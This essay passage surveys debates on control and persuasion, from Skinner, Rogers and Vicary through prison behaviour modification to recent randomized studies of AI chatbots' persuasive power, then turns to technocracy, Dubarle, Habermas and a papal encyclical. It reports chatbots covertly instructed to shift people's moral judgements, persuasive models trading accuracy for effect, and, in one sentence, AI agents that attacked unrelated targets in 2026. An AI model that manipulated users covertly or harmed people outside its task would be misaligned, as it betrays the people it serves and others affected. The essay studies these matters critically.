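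Some cases fit none of these neatly. Imagine a computer tutor that helps a fifteen-year-old with her essays. When she argues for free trade, it praises her warmly. When she argues against it, the comments are correct but brief. The tutor never states an opinion, lies or threatens, and she can stop using it whenever she likes. By the summer she writes better and is a convinced free-trader, though nobody has given her a reason to be one. This is best called control, because the praise would probably lose much of its effect if the tutor's makers told her what it was for. An honest argument can survive that kind of disclosure. (The test is imperfect, since a slot machine keeps its grip on players who know exactly how it works.)

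Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, gave little weight to such distinctions. He observed that people object to changing minds "when the contestants are unevenly matched", which they call undue influence, or when it happens in secret, which they call propaganda. Otherwise, he argued, they allow it, mainly because it doesn't work very well. On his view, a human teacher who smiles at some answers and frowns at others is doing what the tutor does, only less consistently.

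### Rogers against Skinner

Skinner had become known for showing that rats and pigeons repeat whatever brings them a reward, and that an experimenter who controls the rewards can build up elaborate behaviour. Rogers had founded a school of psychotherapy in which the therapist listens and tries not to direct, but he took the new science seriously. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, he complained that few people knew how far it had advanced or saw the ethical and political problems it raised.

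*Science* published their debate in November 1956. Skinner argued that everyone controls other people and is controlled by them. He counted inducement and persuasion, which we approve of, as control, along with coercion and compulsion, which we condemn. The approved kinds are weaker or harder to notice, so the person being controlled can feel they chose freely. Skinner wanted psychologists to find out which kinds of control benefit people, and he expected despotism to be among the first kinds abandoned once they had.

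Rogers replied that the purposes of science have to be chosen outside science. An engineer can work out how to build a bridge, but someone must first decide that it should be built. Similarly, a science of behaviour can be used to compare methods of control, but not to determine whether controlling people is a good policy. As further evidence, Rogers said that therapy clients became submissive and rigid when therapists tried to manage them, but more open and creative when therapists held back. Skinner doubted that any therapist had held back, and answered that when a therapist gives up control, it passes to "forces in other parts of the client's world", such as a family or an employer.

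Dooley concludes that the two men talked past each other because each had ruled out the other's evidence in advance. That seems right about free will. But Rogers had the stronger argument about purposes, since Skinner's dislike of despots was a value he brought to his science rather than one he found there. Skinner had the stronger argument about therapy. In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax analysed recordings of one of Rogers's own cases and found that Rogers responded more warmly to some kinds of statement than to others, and that the patient came to make several of the favoured kinds more often. This was only one case, but Rogers seems to have behaved a little like the tutor without meaning to.

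### Skinner's answer to Lewis, and the question of who controls the controllers

*Beyond Freedom and Dignity* took the argument to a mass audience. *Skinner's Utopia*, published in Time just before the book came out, said the book's message was that we can no longer afford freedom and must replace it with control.

Much of the book argues that the gentle methods liberal-minded people prefer are also forms of control. Socrates claimed to draw a geometrical theorem out of a slave boy who already knew it in his soul, but Skinner says the boy learned nothing and could not have repeated the proof alone. A teacher who only chooses the reading still makes some conclusions more likely than others. A child who gets up by the clock instead of a parent's nagging has exchanged one form of control for another. Skinner says that neighbours who merely approve and disapprove of one another exert as much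 control as a police state does over its citizens. He concludes that if our surroundings shape us anyway, we may as well design them.

Using "control" broadly enough to cover both neighbours and a police state hides a difference between them. Two influences can be equally effective without being equally bad. You can argue with your neighbours or move away, but a police state can prevent both. If every influence counts as control, calling something control doesn't help us decide whether to fear it. We still need the distinctions that Skinner's opponents were trying to draw.

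Skinner welcomed the abolition that Lewis dreaded, and answered him by name. He said science was abolishing only "autonomous man", an imaginary inner person we credit with any action whose causes we haven't found. Actual people would carry on as before, and we would understand them better. Lewis had also complained that some people would decide what others become. Skinner replied that this was inevitable in the evolution of any culture, because the people who design the surroundings are rarely the ones who grow up in them.

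The first reply mostly does not address Lewis's point, because a few people could decide what everyone else will want whether or not there is an inner self to abolish. The second concedes his point but does not address the difference between control by many parents and control by one planning office.

Critics asked who would control the controllers. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, Skinner argued that people should instead ask under what conditions they act like tyrants and under what conditions they act with good will. His remedy was countercontrol, which means arranging matters so that what happens to the controlled has consequences for the controller. He liked a cartoon in which one laboratory rat boasts to another that it has conditioned the experimenter, who drops in food every time it presses the bar.

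This is a decent theory of accountability, and elections work on roughly the same principle. But the rat cannot end the experiment. Someone has to set up the countercontrol against the controllers' wishes, and the psychology of reward doesn't explain who will. In a review reproduced on chomsky.info (1971), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished Skinner's laboratory work from his speculations about society, which Chomsky thought had so little scientific content that they would suit a libertarian as well as a fascist.

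### Popcorn and a bull

In September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, told reporters in New York that he had flashed the messages "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen of a New Jersey cinema, too briefly for anyone to notice. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18% over six weeks and some 45,000 customers. American and British broadcasters soon barred the method. In 1958 Aldous Huxley, the author of *Brave New World*, treated it as a serious new tool for dictators.

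Vicary never released the data. When he demonstrated the technique to members of Congress and federal officials in January 1958, nobody went to get popcorn, but one senator said he thought he wanted a hot dog. That winter Canada's public broadcaster flashed "Telephone Now" more than 350 times during a Sunday programme, and telephone use did not rise. About 500 viewers wrote in with guesses at the message, all of them wrong. Almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about Vicary's popcorn claim. In 1962 Vicary admitted to the magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to mean anything. Psychologists have since found small effects under narrow conditions. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues showed that flashing the name of a brand of iced tea made people more likely to choose it if they were already thirsty.

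In 1963, José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist working at Yale, stood in a bullring in Córdoba with a radio transmitter while a bull with electrodes in its brain charged at him. He pressed a button, and the bull stopped and turned aside. Newspapers reported that he had switched off its aggression. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), Delgado looked forward to a "psychocivilized society" that would use knowledge of the brain to make people less violent.

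Elliot Valenstein, a brain researcher at the University of Michigan, offered a less dramatic explanation in *Brain Control* (1973). Delgado had put the electrode in a region that helps to govern movement, so the current probably forced the bull to turn, which would have stopped its charge however angry it was. Valenstein's experiments with rats raised a more general problem. Some rats ate whenever he switched on the current, as if the spot he was stimulating controlled hunger. But when he took the food away and kept stimulating the same spot, many began to drink or gnaw wood, which suggested that the current aroused them without determining what they wanted.

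Delgado's method could move muscles. One of his patients could not stop his hand from closing and told him that the electricity must be stronger than his will. But controlling a population this way would require operating on everyone's brain, and even then it would control movements more reliably than political opinions.

### Behaviour modification in prisons

American prisons and mental hospitals used cruder methods on real people. At a secure hospital in Iowa, staff injected inmates with apomorphine, which causes prolonged vomiting, for offences such as swearing or refusing to get out of bed. In California, doctors gave prisoners and patients Anectine, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including the breathing muscles, and lectured them about their conduct while they felt they were suffocating. A federal programme in Missouri called START put troublesome prisoners in bare cells and let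 them earn back ordinary comforts by behaving well.

An account of a conference in Reston, Virginia, written for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, explains why behaviour modification appealed to such places. A prison already controls its inmates' food, company and recreation, so it can reward and punish them more systematically than any parent or employer could. Edward Opton, a psychologist at the conference, called the practice "closet punishment unrestrained by law". He had a point, because the effect of the Iowa injections depended more on confinement than on any discovery about the mind. A prisoner who behaves to avoid an injection may be just as rebellious on the day of release.

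Participants at the conference also discussed Skinner's idea of countercontrol. Some suggested teaching behaviour modification to the inmates so they could use it on the staff. Others asked whether to pay a guard a $1,000 bonus for each released inmate who went a year without arrest. Former patients and prisoners were unimpressed. Janet Gotkin, a former mental patient, said that the real question was who should have the power, and that the idea of consent inside a locked hospital was laughable.

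US Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee on constitutional rights had been investigating behaviour modification since 1971, and its staff published a 651-page study, *Individual Rights and the Federal Role in Behavior Modification*, in November 1974. According to the government's abstract in the NCJRS Virtual Library, the study's initial findings were that interest in predicting and controlling individual behaviour was widespread and growing, and that the federal government was heavily involved. Several departments were funding or approving such research without effective review or standards, and hardly anyone had done anything substantial about the questions of freedom and privacy it raised.

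*A Bad Behavior Sampler from the 1970's* (M. L. A., 2002) reproduces extracts on the drugs, a device for punishing people with shocks by radio, and a planned centre for the study of violence whose staff proposed to use age, sex and ethnicity to predict who would be dangerous. M. L. A. also notes that the subcommittee did not ask about the intelligence agencies. Over the next three years, Americans learned that from 1953 the CIA had tested LSD, hypnosis and other methods in a programme called MKUltra, sometimes on people who did not know they were being tested. The agency never found a reliable way to control anyone.

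Several reforms came before the study, so it was only partly responsible for the changes. In 1973 a federal appeals court forbade the Iowa injections unless the inmate consented in writing and could withdraw that consent. The same year a Michigan court ruled that a man held against his will could not validly consent to experimental brain surgery. Early in 1974 the Bureau of Prisons closed START, and the federal agency that funded crime-control projects stopped paying for medical research on behaviour. That July, after a scandal over doctors in Alabama who had left black men with syphilis untreated, Congress required institutions receiving federal research money to have boards that review experiments on people. Rules issued in 1978 restricted federally supported research on prisoners to a few purposes.

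Behaviour modification survived, mostly where people asked for it. Gradual exposure to a feared object is still among the best treatments for phobias. The critics of the 1970s were right that officials would try out doubtful techniques on people who could not refuse. But both the critics and the enthusiasts overestimated how much the techniques could do to anyone else.

### Measuring persuasion by AI

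Vicary had no proper comparison group. Researchers who study AI persuasion now randomly assign people to a chatbot that tries to change their minds or to a control group, much as in a drug trial.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The average persuasive conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with the control group. The researchers estimated that a system combining every method that increased persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

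Many people fear a machine that finds their weak spots and exploits them, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much personal information helps a model persuade. It added less than half a point to an effect of 8.5 points without it. Information helped most. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Extra training also helped. Freely available models gained 2.3 points when a second model predicted which of a dozen candidate replies would be most convincing and sent that one.

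Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one, or for interactive exchanges. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o about 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A study needs a great many participants to reliably detect that difference of three points, so their larger experiment is the better guide on the effect of conversation.

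Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But lying doesn't seem to make models more persuasive, because a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

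Elections are a harder test because voters have usually heard a good deal about the candidates already. Before the American presidential election of 2024, David Rand and colleagues assigned 2,306 citizens to chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report an effect of 2 to 3 points out of 100, and note that political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effect exceeded 10 points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where fewer people had probably made up their minds. Because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, 2025), most of this influence counts as persuasion rather than control by the test of disclosure.

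### AI against champion debaters

These experiments did not show whether a skilled human would have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. None of the 275 human persuaders measured in the study's first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the view being argued, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

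The debaters then got eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

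AI's advantage therefore seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and only about 12 when slowed down. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually had. This makes the line between persuasion and control less clear. Participants could see each claim and were free to reject it, but nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so Skinner's phrase about unevenly matched contestants fits rather well.

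In another experiment the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. So the effect extends to behaviour, at least when only £1 is at stake.

### Opinions and values

A person can change her opinion without changing her values. Suppose a woman supports rent control because she cares about poor tenants, and a chatbot convinces her that rent control leaves them with fewer homes. She now opposes it for the same reason. To change her values, Lewis's conditioners would have had to stop her caring about poor tenants, or make her care about something else.

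*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this, though not as close as its title suggests. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, and then discussed them with chatbots. For half the cases, the chatbot had secret instructions to push the rating down if it was high and up if it was low. The ratings moved as instructed, and the change was still there two weeks later. But extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing. The researchers report that their checks rule this out, but the comparison cases had started nearer the middle, so they are a weak safeguard. The participants also re-rated the same acts they had discussed, so the study provides little evidence about whether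 they would judge a new act differently.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly. They had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas and fill in a standard questionnaire on how much they value things like achievement, tradition and helping others. Some discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed text written by AI. Those who talked with a chatbot shifted towards personal aims such as achievement and power, and away from social ones. The shift was in much the same direction for all three companies' models, although they had been instructed not to recommend anything.

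| Experiment | What changed at first | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions, by 9.4 points out of 100 on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| American voters, described by Vargiu and Nai | Support for a candidate, by 2–3 points out of 100 | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions, by 12.9 points out of 100 among people surveyed again | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
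| Teng and colleagues | Severe moral ratings, from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 9 | 6.8 after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Weight on personal over social values, by 0.3–0.4 of a questionnaire point | Almost nothing by the next task |

The effects on opinions fade, but some trace can last most of a year. By then, the human persuaders' effect had disappeared, and so had the AI's effect on donations. In the one experiment that measured a broad range of values, the shift disappeared within the session. Psychologists would expect this, since people's values normally change over years. Short experiments are therefore unsuitable for detecting what Lewis feared.

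A good test would randomly assign people to use different AI systems daily for years, then measure how they live as well as how they answer questionnaires. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a step in that direction, a month-long experiment with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day. In the paper's earlier, shorter experiments, people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, which is a narrow change in what people want. Longer trials will be hard to run, especially with children, and if nearly everyone uses similar assistants, there will be few people left to compare them with.

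### How large the power is

Researchers can now measure the power to change political opinions, which earlier enthusiasts only claimed existed. About 15 minutes of typed argument moves people by roughly 13 points out of 100, and around 2 of those points remain after most of a year. An effect of that size would please an advertiser but be nearly useless to a conditioner, because most people stay close to their original views and can hear the other side the next day.

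Outside an experiment, the effect of a single conversation could well be smaller. The participants were paid to sit through the argument, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would do so unpaid. Repetition might make the effect larger, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of many conversations add up. Someone who consults the same assistant every day for years is in much the same position as the girl with the tutor.

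Two points could also decide a close election if one side reached enough voters. Rival campaigns can hire the same model and partly cancel each other out, but the company that built it decides which positions it will argue for and how well. Vargiu and Nai ask who controls this power, as Skinner's critics asked him, and they want companies to disclose what they train their models to do. Without disclosure, countercontrol would be difficult. The courts could stop the injections in Iowa because inmates knew what the staff were doing to them and could complain. Someone whose assistant mentions one side's facts slightly more often would have nothing specific to complain about.

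## Technocracy: rule by experts and by the standard of efficiency

Lewis feared people who could change what everyone else wants, whereas critics of technocracy fear a loss that can happen even if people's wants don't change. A citizen may know what she wants and still have no good way to object when a decision made by specialists, or by a method of calculation, goes against her.

Rule by experts and rule by technical standards often go together, but a country can have either without the other. Italy came under rule by experts in November 2011, when, in the middle of a debt crisis, the economist Mario Monti became prime minister with a cabinet that contained no party politicians. In England, elected ministers are in charge of the health service, but an official body judges new medicines largely by how much they cost for each extra year of healthy life. This technical standard applies whether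 or not the ministers are experts. Voters could reject Monti, whose alliance came fourth in the 2013 election, but a standard is harder to vote out because all the parties in a country may rely on it.

Unease about such standards is older than Butler's fear of machines. In *The Rational Critique of Rationality*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg dates it to the end of the eighteenth century, when organisations began to treat the population as a resource to use efficiently.

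### Scott's engineers and Eisenhower's scientists

The American Technocracy movement wanted experts to be in charge and to apply a technical standard. Technocracy Inc.'s *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott* recounts how Scott, its leader, headed a group of engineers, statisticians and economists who surveyed North America's energy use. When the survey made news in 1932, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and many were ready to believe that businessmen and politicians had failed.

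Howard Scott wanted engineers to run industry, and he wanted energy to replace money. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* describes the plan that he and his associates produced when pressed for details. Every citizen would get an equal share of certificates for the energy the nation used in a year. Unspent certificates would expire, so nobody could build up capital. Harold Loeb, a supporter, promised that no one would have to work more than about four hours a day, four days a week.

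Scott made a political choice when he proposed giving everyone an equal share of certificates, but he presented it as engineering. Engineers can measure how much energy it takes to make a ton of steel, but they can't determine by measurement whether a miner should get more certificates than a clerk, or an invalid more than either. He founded Technocracy Inc. in March 1933, the month Franklin Roosevelt became president, and most Americans put their hopes in Roosevelt instead.

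Nearly thirty years later another president worried about experts who had power without holding office. Dwight Eisenhower's televised farewell address of 17 January 1961 is famous for its warning about a "military-industrial complex", a phrase that the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address* highlights. But Eisenhower (1961) also warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He saw an equal and opposite danger that the government would dominate the nation's scholars through jobs and grants.

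Herbert York, a physicist who had run military research for Eisenhower, later asked Eisenhower whom he had in mind. Eisenhower named Edward Teller, the champion of the hydrogen bomb, and the rocket designer Wernher von Braun. Both men could tell Congress things that few of its members could check. Eisenhower was hardly objecting to expertise as such, because he had appointed his own scientific advisers, who sometimes argued against weapons that others wanted.

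### Marcuse on comfort and consent

Eisenhower thought good statesmen could keep control over the experts. Herbert Marcuse was much gloomier in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He believed that statesmen, managers and workers had all come to accept efficiency as the test of what is reasonable.

Marcuse argued that nineteenth-century industrial society contained a large class of people with every reason to overturn it, since they produced its wealth and lived in filth. Rising wages and job security then gave them a stake in it, while the people who controlled it became hard to identify. Workers know whom to blame when an owner cuts their wages, but a planning department that reports what the market requires seems only to be passing on a fact. Marcuse wrote that "Domination is transfigured into administration", and that what he called the technological veil hides those in control, so people's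 anger has no clear target. Anyone who still objects appears to be against efficiency, and therefore against the comforts it provides.

Marcuse thought that technicians might not be the real rulers. He asked whether they governed, or only planned and carried out what others wanted. He described a circle in which companies depended on the military for orders, while the military depended on companies to tell it which weapons it needed. He was not against machines, and hoped that complete automation would free people from drudgery. As the editor of his essays notes, Marcuse (1941) had regarded technique as neutral and thought that even bureaucratic methods could serve democracy. By 1964 he had concluded that a society builds its ruling interests into the design of its techniques.

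Marcuse used the Caltex oil refinery at Ambès in France to show how completely industry had absorbed its workers. They felt so attached to the firm that their delegates went through its accounts like careful shareholders, and their unions put off wage claims when it needed to invest. But in the same account, management grew nervous when the delegates began to dispute its costs and make economic proposals. Learning the firm's technical language had given the workers a new way to object, which counts against his conclusion.

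The larger theory is difficult to test because Marcuse can explain contentment by saying that the system has shaped people's needs, and can answer any protest by saying that the system will contain it. He admitted that he vacillated in the book between thinking that industrial society can prevent any fundamental change and thinking that some forces might break it open. The next few years brought mass protests over civil rights, Vietnam and pollution, many of them by comfortable students. The protests won important laws but did little to change who decides what companies make. Marcuse also had to explain how he knew that contented people's needs were false. He asked defenders of dictatorship for the people's own good who educates the educators, but he had no good answer to that question himself.

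### Habermas on questions that disappear

Jürgen Habermas gave a more precise account in his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". In *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, a lecture on the same themes, Habermas (1968) distinguishes technical questions, which are about how best to reach a given goal, from practical questions, which in his rather unusual sense are about which rules and goals we should accept for our life together.

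Suppose a government plans a motorway past a small town. This raises a technical question, which route would carry the most traffic for the money, and a practical one, whether the town wants to become a place people drive through. If the inquiry considers only the technical question, a resident who opposes the road has to find an error in the traffic forecast, which she probably can't do. Any other objection seems to report only her feelings, like the man's remark about the waterfall in the textbook Lewis criticizes.

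Habermas thought this had happened to politics as a whole. Since the late nineteenth century, states had taken responsibility for preventing economic crises, and politics had become a matter of keeping the system going. Economic growth in turn depended on science and technology, whose progress seemed to follow a logic of its own. So it looked as though governments had only to do what progress required, and the public had little to discuss. Citizens kept the right to choose between rival teams of administrators. In return for goods and leisure, they gave up a say in the decisions their lives depended on.

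He called this outlook an ideology because it was both false and convenient. People's interests still guided their choices about which research to fund and how fast to proceed. But he found it harder to attack than older ideologies. Defenders of the free market had promised a fair exchange between equals, and a worker could show that he was not getting one. Someone who promises only that the system will function can't be accused of breaking a promise of justice.

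Habermas disagreed with Marcuse about the cause. Marcuse thought a different society might develop a different technology, and even a different science. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, explains that Habermas regarded technology as a project of the whole human species to extend what the body can do. Spectacles improve sight and hammers add to the arm's strength under any government. On this view, the mistake is using engineers' reasoning to decide how people should live.

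Feenberg objects that this view excuses engineers too easily, since designs contain social choices that everyone has stopped noticing. A library with steps at the door can still lend books, but it keeps out people in wheelchairs. Oraldi thinks Habermas can accept this objection if he stops equating technology with technical reasoning. Technical reasoning serves needs that all people share, such as shelter from the rain, but a building's design also reflects particular people's decisions about who can enter.

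Habermas was right that narrowing a question can silence people who have something to say, but he was too pessimistic about how long they would stay silent. In 1975 thousands of people, including many local wine-growers, occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl in West Germany. Scientists helped them challenge official safety claims, and the plant was never built.

### The case for experts

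Some of the writers Habermas opposed accepted his description but approved of what he described. Honneth notes in *The Critique of Power* that the "technocracy thesis" Germans debated in the 1960s was largely conservative, and that its defenders welcomed the spread of technocratic rule. One of them, the sociologist Helmut Schelsky, argued that in a technical state the facts of the case would leave politicians little to decide. His argument assumes that there is one best answer, but the motorway example shows why there often isn't.

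A more modest defence of technocracy is that citizens should choose the goals and leave the means to experts. Few voters can tell whether a bridge will stand, for example, and putting it to a vote would not help. Since 1997 the British government has set the inflation target and the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate to meet it. This protects borrowers and savers from ministers who might cut rates before an election. But choosing the means can also involve choosing between goals. Bringing inflation down in one year will put more people out of work than doing it over three, so the choice of pace is partly a choice about who suffers.

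Experts also often make it possible to object. In 2014 Flint, Michigan, was under a manager whom the governor had appointed to repair the city's finances and who could overrule the elected council. To save money, the city began taking its water from the Flint River. When residents complained about the colour and smell, officials told them the water was safe. In March 2015 the council voted 7 to 1 to return to the old supply, but the manager at the time refused because of the cost. That autumn an engineer from Virginia Tech showed that the water contained lead, a local paediatrician showed that lead levels in children's blood had risen, and the city switched back.

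Flint suffered from rule by a financial standard, and it took other technical evidence to overturn the decision. The residents needed both experts who did not answer to the manager and elected representatives with the power to act on the experts' findings. Without independent scientists, the council could have voted the same way but not known whether the water was harming anyone.

### The governing machine

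On 28 December 1948, a few weeks after Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, the French newspaper *Le Monde* carried a review under the headline "Towards the governing machine". The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had training in mathematical logic. He thought the new calculating machines probably mattered more than the atomic bomb.

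Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints most of the article. Dubarle reasoned from machines that existed or seemed close. Anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a pilot would fly next, and a machine might soon play decent chess. Economic life and public opinion show statistical regularities too, so a machine might collect information about production and markets, combine it with average human psychology, and work out what was likely to happen and what the state should do about it. He thought the obvious inadequacy of ordinary politicians was an argument for such a machine.

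The mathematician John von Neumann had recently analysed games as contests between players who each pursue the best strategy. Dubarle pictured government as such a game, with the state as the best-informed player. The state could outplay everyone else and, without violence, leave them to choose between ruin and cooperating with its plan.

Dubarle then explained why the machine would not arrive soon. People change the rules of the human game while playing it, partly in response to the score. That autumn George Gallup's poll had predicted that Harry Truman would lose the presidency, and Truman had won. Dubarle thought such predictions could be stable only if most people either remained unaware of what was going on, while skilled players exploited their ignorance, or willingly handed their decisions to a few. He feared a world state that would produce "the statistical happiness of the masses"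 through deliberate injustice. In *La machine à gouverner* (2010), the philosopher Mathieu Triclot reasonably calls this vision a dystopia at the birth of computing.

Dubarle's best insight was that a ruler who relies on prediction has a reason to make people predictable. But on present evidence, even AI is a weak tool for making them so.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener quoted the review at length and agreed with much of it. But he thought the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use the machine to control everyone else, not that it would take control by itself. It was far too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's purposeful independence. He added that leaders could do much the same without a machine, through political methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them.

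Wiener believed a kind of governing machine, made of men who followed a mechanical technique, was already at work on both sides of the Cold War. American agencies were applying von Neumann's game theory to war and propaganda, and he suspected that the Russians had improved on it by allowing for their opponents' fatigue. He thought Americans had plenty of know-how but lacked "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. As an example, he described an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano because he was fascinated by the mechanism, not because he liked its music.

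Wiener could dismiss a rebellion by machines because the machines of his day were so simple, but that reason does not apply to the AI agents that attacked unrelated targets in 2026. His warning about the people who use machines still applies, because it does not depend on how clever the machines are. Forethought's would-be dictator, with an army loyal to one person, poses the same danger as Wiener's "block of human beings" but has more capable machines.

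Others have found the continuity striking. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, compares Dubarle with the philosopher Cynthia Fleury, who worried in 2014 that probability was becoming the only basis for decisions. Pièces et main d'œuvre, an activist group in Grenoble, goes further. It traces what it saw as a path towards technological servitude from Dubarle, through a 1980 warning about computerised records, to 2021, when French people had to show a digital code to enter many public places. But France suspended its Covid passes in March 2022, which does not fit that path.

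### What Leo XIV inherits and what he adds

Pope Leo XIV has since written about government and thinking machines with much more authority than Dubarle, who was also a Catholic cleric. Leo addressed AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, which is among the most solemn forms of papal teaching. He signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). *Magnifica Humanitas* begins with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and a better city, and turns to technocracy in the third chapter, chiefly in paragraphs 92 to 112.

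He takes his main idea, the "technocratic paradigm", from his predecessor Francis. In *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, Francis used the phrase for the habit of treating everything as raw material for people to master, and of deciding what to do with it by efficiency and profit. He called this outlook one-dimensional, though he did not cite Marcuse. Because Francis meant rule by a standard rather than by experts, a government of elected non-experts could be fully technocratic in his sense.

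Both popes were influenced by Romano Guardini, an Italian-born priest and philosopher who spent his career in Germany. In letters from Lake Como in the 1920s, Guardini contrasted a sailing boat, whose crew have to work with wind and water, with a liner, whose crew can largely ignore both. He did not want to return to sailing boats. In *The End of the Modern World* (1950), he argued that people's power had grown much faster than their ability to use it responsibly, and he especially feared power that no identifiable person is responsible for. Francis quoted his remark that modern people have not been trained to use power well.

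Leo also says that AI is not neutral. Before anyone uses an AI system, its makers have chosen what it should learn from and which of its mistakes matter most. A program that looks for benefit fraud, for example, will either accuse more innocent people or miss more cheats, and somebody has to set the balance in advance. People often reply that any tool is good or bad according to its use, but this is more plausible for a knife than for AI. Marcuse made a claim similar to Leo's about technique in general, and it is much easier to defend for AI than for hammers. This does not make AI bad, and Leo also calls it a valuable tool that requires vigilance.

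Leo's sharpest objection is that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people decide what its morality will be. This is an objection about power, as it was when Lewis raised it against his conditioners, so it does not conflict with the Catholic view that a majority cannot make something right. It also fits the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which Leo discusses in the previous chapter and which says that larger bodies should not take over decisions that smaller ones can make.

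Leo's objection leaves open whose values developers should use instead. Elected governments have a better claim than companies to speak for the public, but a government that chose the values of every machine would be close to the Leviathan that Dubarle feared. Several competing systems, with published values that users could compare and dispute, might work better than either. This would spread the power to choose values, but it would not ensure that any of the choices were correct.

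Leo's diagnosis comes largely from earlier critics, but he adds that developers cultivate AI systems more than they build them. Training produces abilities that even the developers only partly understand. This changes the old argument about experts. Howard Scott's engineers claimed the right to run industry because they knew how the machinery worked, and Eisenhower's elite knew things that Congress did not. AI developers can show that a system performs well and still be unable to explain a particular answer, so citizens would be deferring to experts who themselves defer to the system.

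Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* describes a "qualitative leap" beyond earlier popes, because Leo uses AI to rethink all of the Church's social teaching. This is a bigger change for the Church than for the criticism of technocracy. The newest part of that criticism is the remark about cultivation.

### Who answers for a refused benefit?

Suppose Maria, a cleaner with a damaged back, applies for a disability benefit and an official refuses her. He may be prejudiced or tired, and another official might have approved her claim. But she can name him, he has to give reasons, and she can tell an appeal panel that he ignored her doctor's letter. She is worse off if he is only following orders. Wiener observed that a person whom an organisation uses as part of a machine really is part of one, even though he is flesh and blood.

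Suppose a fixed formula decides instead. It gives points for each thing Maria cannot do, and she has thirteen when she needs fifteen. Everyone with the same answers gets the same result, and no clerk can favour a relative. But the formula is, in Wiener's phrase, "completely literal-minded", so it does not count the fact that cleaning is the only work she has ever done. She can at least read the formula, show that it used the wrong facts, and blame the ministers who adopted it.

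Even when a formula is simple, it can take years for anyone to be held responsible for its use. From 2015 the Australian government estimated what welfare recipients had earned each fortnight by averaging their income over the year, and demanded money back from people whose earnings had merely varied. The method was unlawful, but officials used it until 2019. The government later agreed to refund or cancel about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission set out which ministers and officials had been at fault.

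Finally, suppose a model trained on 100,000 earlier claims estimates a 71% chance that Maria could return to work within a year. No legislator chose the rule that produced this number. If she asks for an explanation, the official points to the model, and its developer points to its accuracy and to the old records. Some of the people who made those earlier decisions have retired. Everyone may be telling the truth, but nobody has explained why Maria herself could return to work, or why a probability is enough reason to refuse her claim.

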